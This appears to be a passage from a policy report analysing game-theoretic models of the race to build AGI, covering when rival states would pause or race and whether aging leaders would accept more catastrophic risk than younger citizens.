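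A safe victory has a utility of 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and loss of control −C, where W is the winner's advantage. Roussel and colleagues stress that C can exceed 1, so losing control can outweigh the benefit of winning. Their conditions for pausing depend on W and C only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is the utility difference between safe victory and safe defeat divided by the difference between safe victory and loss of control. If we set the utility of losing control to zero by shifting the scale, this ratio is again the stake.

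Allowing C above 1 therefore adds less than it seems to, because Armstrong and colleagues could already represent a catastrophe much worse than defeat by choosing a low e. The more important change is that states must choose between a full pause and a race, and cannot make small cuts in safety instead.

For two equally capable states and the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty, the formulas give three ranges:

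- If the stake is below 0.10, each state should pause whatever its rival does.
- Between 0.10 and 0.39, each should pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects a race.
- Above 0.39, both should race.

If the loser keeps today's level of consumption, states with γ = 2 have a stake of 0.14 and could keep to a mutual pause if they trusted each other. States with logarithmic utility have a stake of 0.54 and would race. If the loser would get half the winner's prize, both kinds of state would pause even without trust. If the loser would fall to a fifth of today's consumption, neither would pause.

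Greater uncertainty about who would win makes pausing easier, because the speed gained by cutting corners is less likely to decide the winner. At the paper's higher level of uncertainty, one limit rises from 0.10 to 0.32 and the other from 0.39 to 0.57. States with logarithmic utility could then keep to a mutual pause if the loser kept today's life, but fear of falling to a fifth of it would still make them race.

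A leader and a laggard may choose differently. Suppose one state's lead is twice the advantage it could gain by racing, uncertainty is low, and both states have logarithmic utility. If the loser keeps today's life, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard should race anyway. The leader still wins about 82% of the time. Since only the laggard's victory is dangerous, the total risk is about 2.7%, compared with 15% if both raced.

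Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. Both are signs of concern, but neither measures C, because people may think catastrophe has become more likely without thinking it any worse. The public's fears may also differ from those of the officials who would decide on a moratorium.

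### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also models two countries choosing between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, c. A country that develops steadily against an accelerating rival finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

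If the rival develops steadily, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost c. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the countries face a coordination problem like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

A, B and c are payoffs, so the model doesn't represent risk aversion directly. We can add it by replacing the fixed cost with an added probability of a catastrophe with utility zero. If x is 0.2 and the second country keeps today's life, mutual restraint is stable when acceleration adds a risk above 37% with linear utility, 18% with logarithmic utility and 4.4% with γ = 2. If the second country instead falls to a fifth of today's consumption, the thresholds become 37%, 23% and 25%. In that case, fear of losing makes countries with γ = 2 harder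 to restrain than those with logarithmic utility.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also finds that a mutual pause is stable above a certain probability of catastrophe, but in its model this probability does not depend on how bad defeat would be. A pause means nobody builds superintelligence, so a country that pauses alongside its rival cannot lose, and one that breaks the agreement is certain to win unless its AI causes catastrophe. Each country therefore faces the same decision as a lone chooser, with a cutoff of 53.5% under logarithmic utility and 14.3% with γ = 2.

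The post describes it as conservative to treat doom as nine times as bad as victory is good, which gives a cutoff of 10%. For people who care only about their own consumption and value a year of life at six years' consumption, a ratio that high requires a γ of about 2.5 or more. People who also care about humanity's survival could have the same ratio with a lower γ.

Fear of defeat is more likely to undermine an agreement to slow AGI development than an agreement to stop it. If both sides keep developing AGI slowly, either may still lose, so each has a reason to cheat. If both stop completely, neither can lose while the agreement holds, although each may fear that the other is working in secret.

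Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them, so countries can reward restraint and punish acceleration while they wait. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady development brings higher returns in the meantime. At a 10% chance of arrival per round, the temptation to win the final prize counts a ninth as much as the difference in interim returns; at 50%, the two count equally. Countries can punish acceleration only if they detect it.

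### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

In all of these models, the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe encourages restraint. In the small model with γ = 2, doubling the loss that both contestants attach to catastrophe, relative to today's life, cuts the risk from 7.1% to 3.8% if the loser keeps that life, and from 36% to 19% if the loser falls to a fifth of it. In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, by contrast, a larger catastrophe deters nobody.

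Tan's players are risk-neutral. AGI is worth V, deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both sides lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: −(1 − π)D.

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, but the leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss.

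For example, suppose deployment costs 1 and AGI is safe with 90% probability. Players deploy once V reaches about 1.1. If D is 100, deployment is worthwhile for the leader only when V is above 12.2, and for both players together only when it is above 23.3. If D is 1,000, the leader's threshold rises to 112, but players still deploy at 1.1. The suicide region grows because a larger D raises the V needed to make deployment worthwhile without changing when players deploy.

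This result holds for any utility function, not only a risk-neutral one, because the chance of survival cancels in the same way. Curvature can still matter through the ordinary cost, since a person with γ = 2 who was sure of half the prize would pay almost nothing to lead.

The result also depends on two other assumptions: if one player does not deploy, the rival does so immediately, and the AI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. Tan's model lets safety improve with time, but the comparison gives leader and follower the same deployment date, so holding back never gives safety research more time. In the small model, each contestant's effort adds to the danger, so the size of the catastrophe affects how hard they race.

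The cancellation no longer holds once a second entrant adds risk. Suppose a rival will go ahead with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and anyone who joins the race has a 50% chance of winning. If losers keep today's life, a person with γ = 2 should join only if joining adds less than about seven percentage points to the risk. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 33 points. If losers fall to a fifth of today's consumption, a person with γ = 2 should accept up to 50 additional points, so fear of losing can have almost the same effect as Tan's cancellation.

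Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues that once a rival has accelerated, a country does better to accelerate too. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this holds however large the shared loss is, because the country suffers it either way. But Tan treats the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues begin before either country has chosen. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

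Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but consider that certainty implausible. They argue that a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If they are right, Tan's model leaves out the most important effect of holding back, which is its influence on the rival's choice. The model's conclusion is more convincing for the last days before deployment, when a rival may be ready to act and there is little time to negotiate.

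A larger potential catastrophe can even encourage deployment if each side thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals the size of the catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of safety that a side assigns to its own AI and to its rival's. Tan sees this reasoning in AI company leaders who say they must stay at the frontier to keep ahead of less careful rivals.

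The belief that one's own AI would be safer than a rival's can outweigh the restraint that comes from having enough. If γ = 2 and the loser gets half the prize, winning instead of losing adds only 0.001 units of utility. But a contestant who thinks their own AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the rival's an 80% chance, expects to gain about 0.7 units by leading. Both sides may believe that their own AI would be safer, in which case both will hurry.

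As remedies, Tan proposes that developers post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed without independent safety certification, or that rivals share the prize. Matching the social optimum would take collateral of 2D, which Tan admits nobody could post for an existential catastrophe, but smaller sums would still raise the threshold for deployment. If rivals share the prize, the follower's share must be close to half whenever D is large, because Tan's players value every unit of the prize equally. Players whose utility levels off quickly would need a much smaller share, as in Drexler's argument.

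Monitoring could help too, but its effect depends on timing. Tan expects a leader to slow down if reliable inspections show that its rival is far from AGI. If they show that the leader is about to deploy, the rival may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that publishing exact capabilities carries a similar danger. Inspectors who could confirm that both sides were keeping an agreement, without revealing how close each was to AGI, would reassure them while giving them less temptation to rush.

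## Would aging leaders accept more risk than the people they lead?

The models of rivalry treat a country or company as a single decision maker. In practice a few people will decide whether to launch AGI, and some of them are old. Donald Trump is 80, and Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping are in their seventies. Bostrom points out that old people have a selfish reason to want an earlier launch than young people do. An aging leader might therefore risk the lives of citizens who have much more time left.

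### Fewer years to lose

Someone with 12 years left to live loses less in a catastrophe than someone with 40. The person with 12 years left also gains more from a successful launch if both would then live equally long. The next table shows the highest risk of immediate death each would accept in a now-or-never choice, using Bostrom's assumption that success brings 1,400 more years on average. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

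| How the person values remaining years | 40 years left | 12 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 99% |
| 3% discounting, constant death rates | 44% | 73% |
| 1 − exp(−years/30), certain lifespans | 26% | 67% |

If every year counts equally, age hardly matters, because both people are risking a tiny fraction of 1,400 years. Age matters most in the last row, where utility has a low ceiling. Someone with 40 years left already has 74% of the utility that any lifespan could bring, while someone with 12 years left has only 33%. Believing that a few decades are nearly enough therefore makes a young person cautious but affects an old person much less.

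The constant death rates in the second row are convenient but unrealistic. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age. If they follow that pattern exactly, someone with 12 years left, such as a man in his early seventies in a rich country, has about a 3.5% chance of dying in the coming year, compared with the 8.3% assumed in the second row. For someone with 40 years left, the chance is about 0.17%, compared with the assumed 2.5%.

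With rising death rates, the cutoffs at 3% discounting become 31% and 71%. The younger person becomes more cautious because they are almost certain to live through the next two decades, and discounting gives those years the most weight. The rest of this section uses these rising death rates.

### When to stop waiting

Choosing a launch date is a different problem from deciding whether to launch now or never. Bostrom cites a minimalist model of choosing the date that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder's decision maker wants only to reach a good future and ignores how pleasant life is before the launch. Let S(t) be the probability of surviving until time t, and a(t) the probability that an AGI launched at that time is safe. The decision maker chooses t to maximize S(t) × a(t).

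Waiting raises a(t) but lowers S(t). It is worthwhile as long as

a′(t) / a(t) > m(t),

where a′(t) is the speed at which the probability of safety is rising and m(t) is the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of dying from other causes. In words, the decision maker should wait while the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the percentage chance of dying.

Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%. If the risk is 20%, the chance rises from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. The leader with a 3.5% chance of dying this year should wait in the first case and launch in the second. A citizen with a 0.17% chance of dying should wait in both cases, and even at a risk of 5%, where the relative improvement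 is about 0.5%.

When research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, Binder's rule gives a launch threshold of m / (m + r). The threshold rises as people age, which shortens the wait further.

| | 12 years left | 40 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying this year | 3.5% | 0.17% |
| Risk below which to launch today | 25% | 1.5% |
| Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | none | 13.5 years |
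| Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | 4 years | 18 years |
| Risk at launch after starting at 50% | 32% | 7% |

These two people disagree by 14 years about the best launch date, although they have the same values and the same beliefs about AGI. They would disagree less if AGI made life better as well as longer, because the younger person would then also have a reason to hurry. With 3% discounting and life after AGI twice as good, the thresholds for launching today are 29% and 12%.

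A leader who wanted to serve everyone now alive would use the average death rate. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom mentions amount to about 0.75% of the world's population each year, which gives a threshold just under 7%. The threshold in Bostrom's comparable model is higher, at 18.6%, mainly because a constant death rate of 2.5% overstates how many people would die in the first years of a delay.

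Binder applies his rule mainly to humanity, for which the hazard is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1%, humanity should launch AGI only when the risk from it is below about 1%. He expects selfish actors to gamble more because a person, a government or an ideology is much more likely to perish in a given year than humanity is. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch AGI at a risk of almost 9%.

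He infers that spreading a safety technique could increase the danger if it makes AGI safe enough for a selfish actor to launch but not safe enough for humanity. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from 30% to 20%. The leader in the table would have waited a year and launched at 27%, but will now launch immediately at 20%. The technique still lowers the risk here, and would raise it only if other people would have used the extra year to stop the launch or make it much safer. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses the same effect using the example of an AI company, but leaves open whether the effect is large or small for AI.

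Leaders may also miss the launch because they lose their positions, as when a president loses an election or a board dismisses a chief executive. If a leader cares only about a launch under their own command, the relevant hazard is the chance of losing that command. If that chance is 25% each year, the threshold is about 70%, however young the leader is. Ambition combined with a short term in office could therefore lead to more haste than old age would.

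### Why an old leader might still wait

A successful launch would help an old leader only if the new medicine arrived in time. The next table gives the now-or-never cutoffs, at a 3% discount rate, if rejuvenation comes some years after the launch or if medicine can achieve it without AGI.

| When rejuvenation arrives | 12 years left | 40 years left |
|---|---|---|
| At launch; never without AGI | 71% | 31% |
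| 10 years after launch; never without AGI | 54% | 30% |
| 20 years after launch; never without AGI | 20% | 28% |
| At launch; in 20 years without AGI | 63% | 5% |

With a delay of 20 years, the older person should instead accept less risk than the younger one, because their chance of living long enough to benefit is only about 15%, compared with 91% for the younger person. An aging leader has a special motive to gamble only if they expect AGI to transform medicine within about 15 years.

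Slow progress without AGI has the opposite effect. Rejuvenation in 20 years would give most young people what they want without a gamble, but would come too late for most people in their seventies. The last row therefore has the widest gap between leader and citizen. If the same medicine were only five years away, the older person's cutoff would drop to about 18%.

Many leaders have children and grandchildren, and some care a great deal about how history will remember them. Extinction would destroy all of this, but a leader's ordinary death would not. If a leader values the survival of their family and country as much as their own life after AGI, the cutoff falls from 71% to 35%. If they value it twice as much, the cutoff falls to 24%, which is below the 31% for a younger person who cares about nobody else. But a wish for fame can also make someone want to hurry. Bostrom lists glory, profit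 and influence among the reasons someone might want to speed up the creation of AGI.

Leaders also tend to live well already. If AGI doubled the quality of an ordinary citizen's life but did not improve the leader's, the cutoffs would be 66% for the citizen and 71% for the leader, so the gap caused by their difference in age would almost disappear. AGI might even make a leader's life worse by taking away their power. If it halved the quality of the leader's remaining years, the leader's cutoff would be 41%.

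### What leaders have said about death and risk

On 3 September 2025 a live microphone picked up Putin and Xi, both then 72, talking about living longer. They were walking to a military parade in Beijing with North Korea's Kim Jong Un, according to Global News (2025). To Vima (2025) reported that Xi said people of 70 are still children these days. Putin replied that biotechnology would let doctors keep transplanting organs, so that people could grow younger and perhaps become immortal. Xi mentioned predictions that people might soon live to 150.

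The exchange is evidence that both men find longevity interesting. Troianovski and Buckley's *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants* describes it as small talk, and the published remarks mention neither AI nor any risk worth taking. Both men talked about biotechnology, and if they expected results from it soon, they would have a reason to wait for AGI. But that hope may be misplaced. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) explains that replacing one organ after another is unlikely to stop aging, because aging affects the whole body.

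Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has linked his work on AI to death much more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and he survived an early-stage cancer. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yet in the same essay, from September 2026, he calls on the industry to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

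Binder's rule gives the reduction in risk that would justify such a delay. Over two years, the leader with 12 years left has about a 7% chance of dying, while someone in their early forties, like Amodei, has less than a 1% chance. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay must bring it below about 14% to be worthwhile for the older person, but only below about 19% for the younger one. If research removed a tenth of the risk each year, two years would lower it to about 16%, and only the younger person would favor the delay. If the delay halved the risk, both should favor it.

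Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes two other heads of AI companies who backed Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei. Alberto writes that Trump refused the proposal, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

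The company heads who favoured slowing down are in their forties and fifties, while the heads of government who resisted it are in their seventies and eighties. The argument from mortality predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because it involves only a handful of people and Trump gave rivalry as his reason. The company heads may also have commercial reasons to prefer a joint slowdown. Alberto observes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

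In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the builders' choices change the odds. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But he proposes legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

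As a first voluntary step in this direction, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. Even someone with a life expectancy of 12 years has only about a 0.13% chance of dying during a two-week delay, so fear of death can hardly explain why the period is so short. Competition is a more likely explanation, since each waiting period gives rivals time to catch up.

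rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, advises readers to ignore what the companies say about risk. The post points out that they signed a statement about extinction in 2023 and then sped up, and that they released stronger models after endorsing Amodei's call. This is a fair reason to distrust statements about pace. It does not reveal which motive is behind the speed.

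Some commentators have tried to infer a motive. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Smith (2026) can think of two reasons to build something with a substantial chance of wiping out humanity. The builder may believe that someone else will do it anyway, or may expect to become immortal if it doesn't kill them. In support of the second reason, Smith points out that rich and powerful men have long searched for ways to escape death, and he notes that almost nobody discusses it. Häggström thinks that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. Amodei's two essays on pace mention neither immortality for himself nor glory as a motive, and instead describe curing disease for everyone.

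NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives three reasons why the companies keep building AI: they believe the benefits outweigh the risks, they think they can learn to make AI safe only by building it, and they fear that a less responsible rival will get there first. None of these reasons depends on how long the builder expects to live.

The company heads would not need an unusual fear of death to accept the risks they estimate, either. NDTV reports that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%, and Smith reports that Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%. These figures are all below the 31% risk that a self-interested person with 40 years left would accept in a now-or-never choice. But if that person could wait while research lowered the risk by a tenth each year, they would wait until it was far below 10%, the low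 end of Amodei's range.

### Leader age and war

Older leaders' appetite for risk can also be studied through historical records of conflict. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely both to start militarized disputes and to escalate them.

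The effect of age depended on the type of government. Horowitz and colleagues found that in personalist regimes, where power is concentrated in one ruler, the relative risk of conflict fell as the ruler aged. The effect of age was strongest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. If mortality alone made leaders reckless, we would expect the risk to rise most with age in personalist regimes, because their rulers have the most freedom to act on private interests. But these rulers may also have the most to lose, since they can lose their power and their lives if they are defeated in war.

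The general finding may also reflect how countries choose leaders, since voters who expect a conflict may prefer an experienced older candidate. Age and conflict would then go together even if older leaders were no more aggressive. *Leader age and international conflict* (2024) tries to avoid this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost. It found instead that younger leaders were more prone to conflict. This fits other research in which aggression declines with age, especially among men.

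The later study has the better method for separating cause from coincidence, but neither tests the argument about AGI directly, because winning a border dispute does not add centuries to a leader's life. A leader's willingness to start wars in old age may not predict whether they would gamble on a technology that promised to cure aging but risked their grandchildren's extinction.

### What citizens would accept

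Good evidence on the public would come from asking people of different ages what probability of extinction they would accept for a much longer life. Häggström only guesses at their answers, and surveys about how dangerous AI is don't measure how much risk people would accept. In a 2023 survey that Smith describes, for example, about a third of some 800 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more.

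The study Bostrom cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over offers some indirect evidence. The people making decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time for better health. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less time. Their answers don't give us a cutoff, because they were considering shorter lives in better health rather than a gamble on a far longer life. But the study suggests that people deciding for others can wrongly assume that old people put little value on their remaining years.

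Citizens' interests also vary with age and country. An 80-year-old voter has more in common with an 80-year-old president on this question than with a 20-year-old voter. Bostrom concludes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their younger age does not fully make up for their shorter life expectancy. On self-interest alone, people in poor countries should generally prefer an earlier launch than citizens of the richer states that lead the race.

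An aging leader might appeal to moral views that give priority to the worst off, since Bostrom argues that having few years left is one way of being badly off. He also suggests that, if medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, people now aged around 80 in rich countries can expect shorter total lives than the young. On either measure, older people's wish for an early launch would count for more. But the argument does little for the leader personally, because it is hard to count someone who has had a long life of wealth and power among the worst off. It applies much better to an old person who is also poor or ill.

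Handing the decision to younger people would not guarantee a launch date that suits everyone. Bostrom describes a possible trap in which those in charge are never very old or very sick, so they always prefer to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group with its own reasons to wait has replaced them. He thinks rivalry would probably prevent this, but a single dominant country or an international body could postpone the launch repeatedly while each generation of citizens grew old and died.
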